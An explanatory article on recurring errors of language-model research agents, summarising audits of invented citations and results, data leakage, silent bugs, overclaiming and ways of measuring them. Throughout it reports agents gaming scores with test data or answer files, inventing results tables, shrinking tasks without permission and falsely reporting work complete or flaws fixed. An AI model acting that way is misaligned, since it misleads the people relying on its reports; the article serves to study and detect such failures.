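# Characteristic errors of language-model research agents

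## What is a research agent, and how are its errors found?

A research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out research tasks. Given a question, it can search the literature, write and run code, analyse the output and produce a paper with tables, figures and references, often with no human help after the first instruction. Since 2024 researchers have built many such systems, mostly for work done entirely on a computer, especially machine learning. Auditors who examined their output in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly found the same faults: references to papers that do not exist, numbers that the agent's own files do not support, unnoticed bugs, unfair comparisons, conclusions broader than the evidence supports, and tricks that raise a score without the underlying work.

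A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, files, code execution and instructions. When the model writes a request, for example to run a script, the harness runs the script and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes its next request. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an agent as a pair of one harness and one model. They ran eight such pairs on 100 research tasks, and the average run took 92 steps. Each run leaves a run record, which contains the code, logs, result files and sequence of the agent's actions.

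In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call a system a research agent only if it chooses the next action itself within at least one stage of the research. A chatbot that answers a single question about statistics does not meet this definition, but a program that decides which experiment to run next, runs it and reacts to the outcome does. Such a program makes many of its decisions without a person looking at them.

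### One run, stage by stage

Fei and colleagues divide a run into six stages: planning, literature search, execution, analysis, writing and the agent's final review of its own report. An error can enter at each stage. Suppose an ecologist asks an agent whether a program that recognises bird songs works better on recordings from new sites if its training recordings contain artificial background noise.

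The agent first forms an idea and a plan. It proposes mixing rain and traffic sounds into the training recordings, then looks for earlier work on the same idea. If it searches with the wrong keywords, it finds nothing and labels a well-known technique as new. It can also plan a test that can't answer the research question. For example, testing on old recordings with the same artificial noise added would not measure performance at new sites.

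Next, the agent gathers papers to build on and cite. It may cite one that does not exist, or cite a real paper about bats for a claim about birds.

In the execution stage, the agent divides the recordings into a training set and a test set, writes a function that adds the noise, and trains two classifiers: one that uses the noise and a baseline, which is the existing method that the new one has to beat. Much can go wrong here without any error message. If the agent divides the recordings clip by clip, clips from the same afternoon in the same wood end up in both sets, and the classifier can score well by recognising the wood. This is called data leakage, because information from the test data reaches the method before the test. If the noise function returns the original clip by mistake, the program still runs and prints an accuracy. Programmers call this a silent bug. If the agent adjusts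 the new classifier thirty times but never adjusts the baseline, the comparison favours the new classifier.

Suppose the new classifier then scores 81.2 percent and the baseline scores 80.6. Retraining either one from a different random starting point might move its score by a full point, so the difference could be due to chance. An agent makes an error of analysis if it treats the difference as a real effect, or if it trains ten versions and keeps only the one that got the luckiest score.

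While writing, the agent may misattribute a result, which means reporting a real number as if it came from a different experiment. For example, it may give 84 percent as the accuracy at new sites when that figure came from the old ones. It may also fabricate results, such as filling a table with figures for a second collection of recordings that it never used. Or it may overclaim by concluding from one collection in one country that the method makes wildlife monitoring reliable everywhere.

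The last stage should catch these errors, but the same model that wrote the paper also reviews it. The systems that Fei and colleagues studied did not require the agent to change its report after the review. The agent can write in its notes that the baseline was too weak and leave the abstract unchanged. Where an automatic score decides whether a run has succeeded, metric gaming is also possible at several stages. This means raising the score without doing the work that the score should measure. In the bird example, the agent might find a file with the correct test answers and copy them into its program's output.

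Errors also carry over into later stages. If the agent splits the recordings so that information leaks between the training and test sets, the measured accuracy will be inflated. The agent then uses that accuracy in its analysis and reports it confidently in the abstract, although it may have done the analysis and the writing correctly.

### The AI Scientist and its first independent audit

Automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the Robot Scientist programme, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes two decades ago. The programme logged each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form so that others could audit every claim. Language-model agents can attempt a far wider range of tasks, but they do not keep this kind of record.

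*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first widely known system to write whole papers, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. A person supplied a small, working experiment as a template. The system proposed ideas, checked their novelty against an academic search engine, edited the template through a coding assistant and ran up to five rounds of experiments. It then wrote the paper section by section and passed it to an automated reviewer. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce.

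Lu and colleagues also published a list of the agent's faults. One of its papers named the wrong processor, a detail the agent had no way of knowing. The same paper described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better. An early version of the instructions told the agent always to include ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. When the agent had not run any, it sometimes invented the whole table of results. The developers fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

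In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) report the first thorough test of the system by outsiders. They had it work on recommender systems that use less energy, gave it two starting ideas and let it add ten. It labelled all twelve as new, including micro-batching, a standard training technique. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers. Four of these contained wrong or invented numbers, and the median paper cited five works.

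One of those experiments combined several errors. It concerned a lower-energy variant of cross-validation, the practice of testing a model on several portions of the data in turn. The agent planned to vary the number of portions from two to five, but its code kept the number at two. It also never re-ran the standard procedure for comparison. The variant appeared to perform better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because by design it can only save energy. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed all the serious faults.

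Beel and colleagues likened the papers to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment. Each paper cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human labour. Their audit covered one dataset, one template and one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The system and the audit set the pattern for later work, but both are now too old to be a good guide to current failure rates.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that needed no template. The team picked three papers from the system's larger output and submitted them in 2025 to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold at the workshop, which accepted 70 percent of submissions.

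Agents of late 2026 do much more than earlier ones. Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tackled 107 problems from recent conference papers and beat the best published human method on 86 of them, by an average of 25 percent in relative terms. At each main stage a critic agent accepts the work, discards it or sends it back for improvement, and objections from a simulated reviewer trigger new experiments. On the project page, Nam and colleagues report an audit that re-ran the code behind the papers and found no invented references among 1,814.

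Other recent agents did worse when audited. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading agents on 15 open scientific problems, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check. This is compatible with ScientistTwo's result because the tasks differ. ScientistTwo works towards a published score and can measure its progress at every step, while about half the problems in *Into the Unknown* have no single number to improve, so the agent has to decide what would count as an answer.

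### How auditors find the errors

The oldest method is to have an expert read the paper. A specialist can recognise an old idea under a new name, notice that a comparison is missing, or doubt a result that looks too good. But no reader of the bird-song paper could tell whether the noise function worked, which recordings produced the 84 percent, or how many runs the agent discarded, because the text would be the same whatever the answers were.

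Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much access to logs and code helps in detecting faults. For each of four faults, including data leakage and the selective reporting of good results, they assembled 200 agent projects, half with the fault and half without, and had a language model classify them. Its accuracy was 51 percent with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent with the logs and code as well. The projects and the model were the same in both conditions, so the gain comes from the extra material. A human expert given only the paper might well have done better than this model, but would have lacked the same information.

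*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 117 agent-written papers. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave papers by the best of three agents a mean score of 5.45 out of 10. Its averages for human papers at a top conference were 5.34 for rejected papers and 5.59 for accepted ones. Reviewers with access to the files scored the three agents between 0.4 and 0.9 points lower. This comparison is less controlled, because these reviewers also used different models and instructions.

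An auditor with access to the run record can check what a reader of the paper cannot, by taking a claim and looking for the file that should support it. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that produced papers in bulk. Reviewers checked every claim this way and wrote 282 reviews. They found methods that did not match the code and numbers that could not be traced to a source, both of which a well-written text hides. Finding a number somewhere in the files proves little. The auditor has to determine which run produced it, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*.

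A paper can match its record perfectly and still be wrong, because the run it names may have produced the 84 percent but tested the wrong thing. An auditor also cannot find errors that left no trace in the record. Fei and colleagues give the example of an agent that never considers a second hypothesis, so the record contains nothing to compare with the first. Auditors often have no full record to examine. Of 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent came with published code, but only 38 percent came with the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that others need to repeat a run.

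In a controlled test, the researcher builds a task in which one particular fault would produce a recognisable result, then checks for that result. Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so that no agent could know the answers from its training. In some runs they secretly reversed 20 percent of the test labels. A program that has learned the rule perfectly then scores about 80 percent, so a much higher score means that something is wrong.

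The second version of the AI Scientist reported 100 percent in two of its ten runs at this setting. According to Luo and colleagues, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and its papers did not always disclose the change. It had not used the test answers, which was the fault the trap was built to catch, and the researchers needed the code to tell the two faults apart.

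Luo and colleagues also tested how an agent chooses which experiment to report. Researchers normally choose between versions of a method by their results on training and validation data, and keep the test data for a final measurement. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate now had the worst test score. A sound procedure would still make the same choices. The AI Scientist never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but picked it in 49 percent of 200 trials afterward.

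Since nothing else had changed, the test scores must have caused the choice. An ordinary audit can seldom establish cause in this way. However, a trap misses most faults it was not designed to catch, and a puzzle about coloured shapes cannot show how often an agent errs in ordinary research.

### Model judges, and how to judge them

Run records are long, and Fei and colleagues found it too expensive to have experts read all 800 of theirs. Most large audits therefore rely on a model judge, a language model that grades or audits another system's work. The simplest kind reads a text and returns a verdict. A more elaborate judge is an agent that opens the files, runs code and must support each fault it reports with a log line, a file name or an exact value. Both kinds make mistakes, so auditors compare a sample of their verdicts with those of human experts.

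Recall and precision are two measures of how well a judge finds errors. Suppose a batch of papers contains 20 real errors, and a judge reports 16 errors, of which 12 are real. Recall is the share of the real errors that the judge found, 12 of 20, or 60 percent. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 12 of 16, or 75 percent. Either figure alone can mislead, because a judge that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but be useless.

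Recall is the harder of the two to measure, since nobody knows how many errors a real paper contains. One solution is to plant them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) inserted five known errors into each of 23 research packages and counted how many of the 115 an automated auditor found. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the measured recall is too high.

Agreement between two raters needs a correction for luck. Suppose two people each label 100 papers, each calls 80 of them faulty and 20 sound, and they agree on 84. That sounds impressive. But two people who handed out the same labels at random would agree on about 68, because both would call most papers faulty (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

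kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In 50 runs that experts had labelled, Fei and colleagues found that a judge that read only the transcript, in a single pass, matched the experts on 85 percent of labels, but its kappa was only 0.53. A judge with access to the files matched them on 92 percent, with a kappa of 0.75. The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another after five rounds of refining their definitions together.

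A high kappa shows that raters apply the same standard, but they can still make the same mistake. A different judge may apply a stricter or looser standard to the same work. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a second model to re-grade 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*, it passed twice as many as the first model had.

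## What kinds of error recur, and how common is each?

Two audits from the second half of 2026 are large enough to show which errors are common. Fei and colleagues sorted the faults in 800 runs into 45 patterns. Lee and colleagues graded 135 papers against conditions that scientists had set, and none met all of them. In both audits, the most common faults were reports that misdescribed what the agent had done or drew conclusions that its results did not support. Crashes and outright cheating on a score were less common. A much smaller study, of four projects, helps explain how reports diverge from the work.

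### What the agents had to do

Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 published papers, removed those that required laboratory work or unavailable data, and wrote 100 tasks from the rest, covering seven scientific fields. They told the agent what researchers had believed before each paper appeared and what remained unexplained, but not its method or findings. In 70 tasks, the agent got no feedback on whether it was getting closer to an answer. The other 30 had an explicit target, such as the best published score.

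Each of the eight pairs of model and harness attempted every task once, with fixed limits on time and on how much text the model could process. Six models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5 mini in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. Because the same patterns appeared in all eight pairs, Fei and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the models. The experiment can't establish this, since no model ran in more than one harness.

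The tasks in *Into the Unknown* came from ten scientists, mostly at US national laboratories, who proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. To the scientists' knowledge, nobody had published any of these follow-ups, and each would merit publication if done well. The scientists also said what a successful paper would have to show. A language model turned their answers into task descriptions and grading checklists, which the scientists then corrected in 112 places.

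Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups. They received the original paper with its code and data, and the task description listed every condition the judge would check. They had no time limit, and the harness restarted any agent that stopped before it considered its paper complete, for up to five rounds. Hidden requirements and lack of time are therefore unlikely to explain the agents' errors.

Lee and colleagues judged each paper on three conditions:

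- Integrity: the paper describes the work honestly. For example, every number in it traces back to an entry in the logs.
- Completeness: the agent has delivered all the required parts of the paper, code and records.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the standard that the scientist set for a publishable follow-up.

Each condition consists of many questions. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, had access to all the files and answered every question four times. A paper passed a question only if at least three of the four answers were favourable. Under the strict rule, a paper that failed one question failed the whole condition, and 21 of the 135 papers passed on integrity, one on completeness and none on sufficiency.

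The strict scoring rule accounts for only some of these failures. Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule, which passes a paper on a condition if it satisfies at least 90 percent of the questions. The number of passing papers then rises to 31 for integrity, 15 for completeness and 12 for sufficiency, so more than three quarters of the papers still fail on integrity.

On completeness, the judge found required files or records missing or inadequate in 128 papers. This result is the least informative about the science, because the missing or inadequate items included some that journals seldom ask for, such as a dated plan written before the tests and a separate training log for each random seed. On sufficiency, where the failures are more serious, 83 papers missed the scientific targets and 104 had an inadequate analysis or explanation.

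### Which errors were most frequent

Fei and colleagues classify every fault by its root cause and by the stage of research where it appears. The stages run from planning to final review, with an extra group for faults that spread across stages. An invented reference and an invented table of results, for instance, belong to different stages but have the same root cause, because in both cases the agent made a claim without evidence.

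The audit recorded 12,712 instances. It counted each pattern at most once per run, so the average run showed about 16 of the 45 patterns. They fall under four root causes:

- Integrity and alignment, 33.5 percent of instances: the agent reached its goal by an unsound route, for example by choosing a test that its method could not fail, or it hid what had gone wrong.
- Grounding and faithfulness, 31.0 percent: the agent's claims did not match its code, data, logs or sources.
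- Cognitive depth and adaptability, 27.6 percent: the agent searched or reasoned too shallowly, or did not change course when it should have.
- Engineering robustness, 7.9 percent: programs crashed, calculations became unstable, or output files were missing or broken.

The most common single pattern, in 82.5 percent of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own review and did not fix it. In 78.1 percent the agent exaggerated its findings or concealed failures, and in 77.5 percent its conclusion did not follow from its method. In 72.1 percent the code differed from the method described in the report. The agent validated its work circularly in 69.0 percent, for example by testing a model on data that the model had produced. In 68.1 percent it chose a measure that did not fit the research question.

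The agent invented material less often. It made up results in 15.6 percent of runs and used invented or untraceable sources in 26.4 percent. These rates varied more between models than the rates of unsupported claims did.

Engineering faults are the smallest group, but they can do serious damage. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed a competent study in computational chemistry but left two pairs of brackets out of its results file. The grading program could not read the file and scored the run zero. In another run, the same model cited a normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar for free zinc in a cell, then simulated healthy cells at 0.46 picomolar. This made the increase in its simulated cancer cells look at least 20 times too large.

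The engineering group's 7.9 percent share does not mean that the agents' code was usually right, because many coding faults count towards other groups. A program that runs smoothly but carries out the wrong method falls under grounding, and one that leaks test data falls under integrity. The engineering group has only seven of the 45 patterns, which partly explains its small share. It mostly contains faults that stop a program or visibly damage its output, and an agent can notice and repair many of those.

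Sorting the instances by stage gives a similar result. Analysis accounts for 21 percent of them, writing for 15 percent, and execution and the final review for 14 percent each. Literature search has the smallest share, at 10 percent. Writing ranks second even though it has only four patterns, the fewest of any stage.

The integrity failures in *Into the Unknown* fall into seven categories:

- The paper did not match the code (90 papers).
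- Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85).
- The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed (68).
- The agent used held-out test data during development (23).
- Comparisons or conclusions were misleading (21).
- The paper misreported the results of a baseline (15).
- The program contained fixed values that the paper presented as computed results (2).

A paper can fall into several categories, and the 114 that failed averaged 2.7 categories each. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 released judgments, four for each paper, question by question. They too found that papers mostly failed the questions that compare the text with the work. Papers almost never failed the questions designed to catch overt cheating.

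The two audits thus agree on the main point, although they used different tasks and judges from different companies. They disagree about overclaiming, which Fei and colleagues found in 78.1 percent of runs. The nearest category in the audit by Lee and colleagues, misleading comparisons or conclusions, covers 21 of 135 papers, or 16 percent. Lee and colleagues told the agents the rules of conduct in advance, which probably explains part of the difference. Their judge also answered a fixed set of questions, while the judge used by Fei and colleagues was told to report any defect it could prove. The reported share of papers with a given error therefore depends heavily on what the judge looks for.

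### How much the counts depend on the judge

In the audit by Fei and colleagues, the judge was an agent running on Claude Opus 5. It was instructed to find between 25 and 40 problems in each run, or 16 to 20 where a single fatal problem had left little to examine. A program checked the length and detail of each analysis. If an analysis fell short, the judge had to start again and report at least five more problems than before. A judge with this quota might pad its list with trivial or doubtful problems.

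On the 50 runs that human experts had labelled, the judge's precision was 85 percent and its recall 81 percent, so it missed slightly more patterns than it wrongly added. By the experts' standard, the total of 12,712 is therefore not inflated. However, the experts used the same list of patterns and had refined its definitions on the same 50 runs. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for individual patterns, so a gap of a few percentage points between two patterns means little. They also consider the rates for cognitive depth less certain, because the judge has to interpret the agent's reasoning there instead of comparing two files. That category includes the most frequent pattern, in which the agent finds a flaw and leaves it uncorrected.

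Nine of the ten auditors work at the company Prentis AI. The team has published the tasks, runs and labels, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

Lee and colleagues also compared their judge with expert scientists. They gave the scientists three anonymous agent-written papers on their own topics and split the responses into separate criticisms. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met its goal. Where the checklists covered a criticism, it agreed with 83 percent of those about major weaknesses and 64 percent of those about scientific quality. Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists to check a paper against its code and logs, so the test supports the verdicts on sufficiency more than the 114 integrity failures.

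The integrity verdicts have been tested for consistency. GPT-6 Astra judged 52 papers four times each and reached the same verdict every time for 86.5 percent of them, compared with only 69.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The re-grading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed that a different judge can also be much more lenient. The figure of 114 is therefore best read as the result of one strict judge. The ranking of the categories is probably more reliable than the total, since the most common ones resemble those in the other audit.

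Neither team applied the same procedure to human-written papers, so these frequencies do not show whether agents make such errors more often than people do.

### How the work and the report come apart

Both audits mostly record faults found after the work was done. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe faults they watched develop. They built a system of six agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and used Claude Code to write programs and papers, then tried it on four machine-learning ideas. Three projects failed during the experiments or when the results came in. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

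They describe six recurring ways of failing:

- Defaults from training data: the coding agent installed an old version of a software library after instructions to search for the newest one.
- Implementation drift: when the agent met an obstacle, it replaced the planned method with something simpler and more familiar.
- Loss of context: in long projects the agent forgot earlier decisions and made up new settings instead of looking them up in its plan.
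- Overexcitement: the agent announced a successful result when its program had produced only a dummy signal with an error of exactly zero.
- Weak domain knowledge: the agent went on testing a hypothesis although its baseline performed 95 percent below the published level.
- Weak scientific taste, meaning poor judgment about experiments: the agent tested one idea with a single random seed, so it could not tell an effect from chance.

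Implementation drift can make a paper disagree with its code. One plan called for a new combination of a learned model of an environment and a planner that searches through possible actions. Training was so slow that the run reached its time limit after 1 percent of the steps. The agent treated the delay as a bug and switched to a standard technique that left out the new idea, but the original plan remained in the project folder. An agent that writes the paper from such a plan, or from an optimistic summary, will describe a method that never ran. Trehan and Chopra traced some of the false reports of success to an evaluating agent that relied on summaries from the experimental stage and did not examine the raw logs.

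This study gives no frequencies. It covers four ideas in one field, with one or two runs of each, and uses models from 2025. It describes its observations as qualitative and did not test which changes to the system prevented which failures.

Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer agents when they read 64 runs by hand. In 21 of these runs, the agent reduced the task without permission. One task required an image-processing experiment with 64 filters, which are small patterns that the program learns from pictures. GLM-5.3 read the requirement and estimated that the full experiment would take too long. It used 16 filters with fewer and smaller images, although no deadline forced it to, and then reported that the run met all the criteria.

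Weak checking was even more common, appearing in 58 of the 64 runs. In one of them, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list from the faulty schedule instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 complete. The four missing experiments never ran, and the agent relied on the same check in later reviews. In 34 runs, the agent identified a missed requirement but recorded the shortfall or settled for a weaker result instead of continuing to work on it.

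### The three lists side by side

The table below sorts the three sets of findings into six types of error. The second column gives percentages of the 800 runs by Fei and colleagues, the third gives counts from the 135 papers by Lee and colleagues, and the last gives the failure modes of Trehan and Chopra.

| Type of error | Patterns in 800 runs | Categories in 135 papers | Modes in four projects |
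|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | Citations or methods made up during writing (39.0%); invented or untraceable sources (26.4%); citations that do not support the claim (19.0%) | No category | No category |
| Results never obtained | Code differs from the reported method (72.1%); claims with no trace in code or logs (60.5%); invented results (15.6%) | Paper and code disagree (90); numbers contradict the evidence (85); false claims of completed work (68) | Implementation drift |
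| Unnoticed bugs | Bugs or noise taken for findings (52.4%); execution faults (25.8%); unchecked data or units (22.4%) | No category | Defaults from training data; loss of context |
| Unfair comparisons | Circular validation (69.0%); misuse of statistics (51.9%); missing baselines or ablations (46.8%) | Misleading comparisons or conclusions (21); misreported baselines (15) | Weak domain knowledge; weak scientific taste |
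| Overclaiming | Flaws found but not fixed (82.5%); exaggeration or concealed failures (78.1%); conclusions that do not follow (77.5%); omitted limitations (62.2%) | Misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) | Overexcitement |
| Metric gaming | Fitting to the grader or leaking test data (10.1%) | Held-out data used in development (23); fixed values presented as results (2) | No category |

The categories fit the rows only roughly. A mismatch between paper and code may come from a silent bug or a false report, and an agent can leak test data by accident. The 21 papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions appear in two rows because the category covers both.

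An empty cell does not show that an error was absent. For example, Lee and colleagues' integrity check has no category for bugs because it mainly compares a paper with its files, and the two can agree even when the code is wrong.

The low overall rate of metric gaming may understate how often agents do it when they have a score to raise. Only 30 of the 100 tasks in the larger audit, or 240 of the 800 runs, had an explicit target. The audit found fitting to the grader or leakage in 81 runs. If most of these were among the 240, the rate for runs with a target would be close to one in three.

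Some common errors have no row in the table because they arise in planning. In 52.5 percent of the 800 runs, the experiment did not test the agent's own hypothesis. One task concerned how quickly heart disease develops in different groups of patients, which requires data on when each patient falls ill. Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated patients with and without the disease but included no dates of onset, then compared several standard classifiers, none of which could answer the question.

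In 44.6 percent of runs, the agent set up its hypothesis so that no result could refute it. For example, GLM-5.2's hypothesis was that research combining three technologies was a new field rather than an established one. Under its test, the hypothesis would fail only if more than half of the papers in its collection already combined all three, but its search terms were so narrow that fewer than 1 percent could qualify.

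## Do agents invent their sources?

Language models are notorious for citing papers that do not exist. Research agents do this less often, because they can look papers up instead of recalling them. In tests published in 2026, most of the agents' references led to real papers or web pages, but many of those sources did not support the sentence that cited them.

A citation can be wrong in four ways. Most of the examples below come from *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), a study of false references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The last comes from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

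- Nonexistent source: nobody ever published the work. One reference named "John Smith and Jane Doe" as the authors of a journal article on avatars in virtual environments.
- Wrong details: the work exists, but the reference misdescribes it. A reference to a real paper on reasoning left out two of its authors, added someone who was not an author, and named the wrong conference.
- Wrong paper: the link or identifier works but leads to a different paper. A reference to a supposed paper on learning from few examples carried the identifier of a real paper with other authors and another title.
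- Unsupported claim: the reference is correct, but the paper does not show what the citing sentence says. For example, a paper reports that sentiment analysis has difficulties on Twitter, and the sentence extends this to all social media.

One citation can combine several of these faults. Of the 100 false references that Ansari classified, 29 had an identifier for an unrelated paper as a secondary fault, often alongside an invented title. A reader who follows the identifier sees a real paper and may not notice that it is the wrong one.

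### References from memory and from search

A model writes a reference from memory as it writes any other text, by choosing likely continuations. It has learned what references in a field look like, so when it doesn't remember a particular paper, it can fill the gaps with plausible names and titles. It has more gaps to fill on obscure subjects. *How General-Purpose LLMs Are Deepening the Reproducibility Crisis in Life-Science Research*, by drefevretis, describes a study in which GPT-4o invented 6 percent of its references on major depressive disorder but 28 percent on binge eating disorder. Of the invented references that included a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, 64 percent had one that belonged to an unrelated paper.

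A search tool can supply the details instead. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay explains a design in which the model never writes a reference. Each document the search returns has a unique code, and the model puts only this code after a sentence. An ordinary program then checks that the code belongs to one of those documents and replaces it with the full reference from the database.

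When the model cites a source by inserting a code that software replaces with a reference from a database, it cannot invent an author or a title, although the reference will repeat any mistake in the database. The model still chooses which code goes after which sentence, so it can cite the wrong document or misread the right one. An agent that writes out links or identifiers itself can still invent them.

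### OpenBioRQ

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested separately whether the papers agents cite exist and whether those papers support the agents' claims. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsettled biomedical questions, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. The questions therefore have no answer key from which a model could reproduce the expected source. The agents could search ten biomedical databases, in up to ten rounds, before answering.

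The citation audit covered three models with downloadable weights: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Of their 4,863 citations, only about 35, or 0.7 percent, had an identifier that matched no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the checking program had recorded identifiers as missing when busy databases temporarily refused its requests. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other two models. About 15 percent of its identifiers did not exist, and most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it had written from memory.

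Jeong used GLM-5.1 to judge whether the title and abstract of each cited record supported the claim. Of 4,649 citations to real records, the model rated 37.4 percent as fully supporting the claim, 46.7 percent as partly supporting it and 15.9 percent as not supporting it.

Jeong calls this last group "wrong-paper" citations, but the group includes two of the four faults. In one case, an agent gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of mRNA vaccines and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that does not mention vaccines. In other cases, the agent may have cited the paper it intended but misread it. The audit does not show how many citations are of each kind.

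The 15.9 percent also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 put the rate at 10.6 percent for the same citations. Reading only abstracts does not seem to have inflated the figure, since a check of 149 citations against full texts gave 16.1 percent. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, and no medical experts have yet checked the verdicts. Between one in ten and one in six citations probably failed.

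DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72 percent of the judged citations, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model. With GLM-5.1 as the judge, the rate was 13.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and 20.2 percent for Qwen3.6. GLM-5.1 itself had the worst rate, 56.7 percent, but on only 97 citations. Jeong also had leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answer the hardest questions but did not audit their citations.

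The low rate of nonexistent identifiers is weaker evidence than it seems that agents rarely invent sources. PubMed, the main database of medical papers, numbers its records with few gaps, so a plausible number that an agent makes up will usually belong to a real paper and pass the existence test. Trial registries leave many more numbers unused, which may be why GLM-5.1's invented identifiers were found there. DeepSeek-V4 answered 31.3 percent of the questions in one large set without using any tool, so at least some of its citations probably came from memory.

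### Deep-research tools

Deep-research tools search the web and write long reports with links. A made-up web address is much less likely than a made-up PubMed number to lead anywhere, so checking for dead links is a better test for invented sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

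By this measure, between 3 and 13 percent of the links were invented. The two deep-research agents had a combined rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for eight models with a simpler search function. Google's agent caused most of the difference, with a rate of 13.3 percent compared with 3.5 percent for OpenAI's. The archive may have missed some pages that did exist, and the ten systems are now old.

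Dead links are often easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a program that tests links, so that they could replace bad ones before answering. The share of dead links fell from 5–16 percent to below 1 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) followed the links in reports by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported the claims in only 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

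These rates probably understate how well the models cited. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a link at the end of a passage applied to every earlier sentence without its own link, including sentences the model may not have meant it to support. Their judge also counted unclear cases as unsupported.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. They suggest that a model with a lot of material loses track of which source contained which fact, but they did not test this explanation directly.

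### How real sources come to be miscited

Agents often cite pages they have not opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 percent of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An excerpt that short can state a finding but leave out the conditions under which it holds.

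A model judge then compared each report's main conclusions with the full text of the cited documents. It rated 29 percent of Luna's conclusions and 61 percent of Sonnet 5's as materially stronger or broader than the evidence. The judge may be too strict, since a human rater agreed with only 62 percent of such verdicts.

Singha Roy and colleagues next gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The rates fell to 12 and 25 percent. Either change alone helped much less, so an agent that has access to a paper must also look for its limits.

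Citations can also go wrong when several agents work on one report. Typically, one agent searches, another writes notes and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the text. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's output with its input in three open-source systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 1 to 15 percent of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote notes from many sources made mistakes in 71 percent of its sentences.

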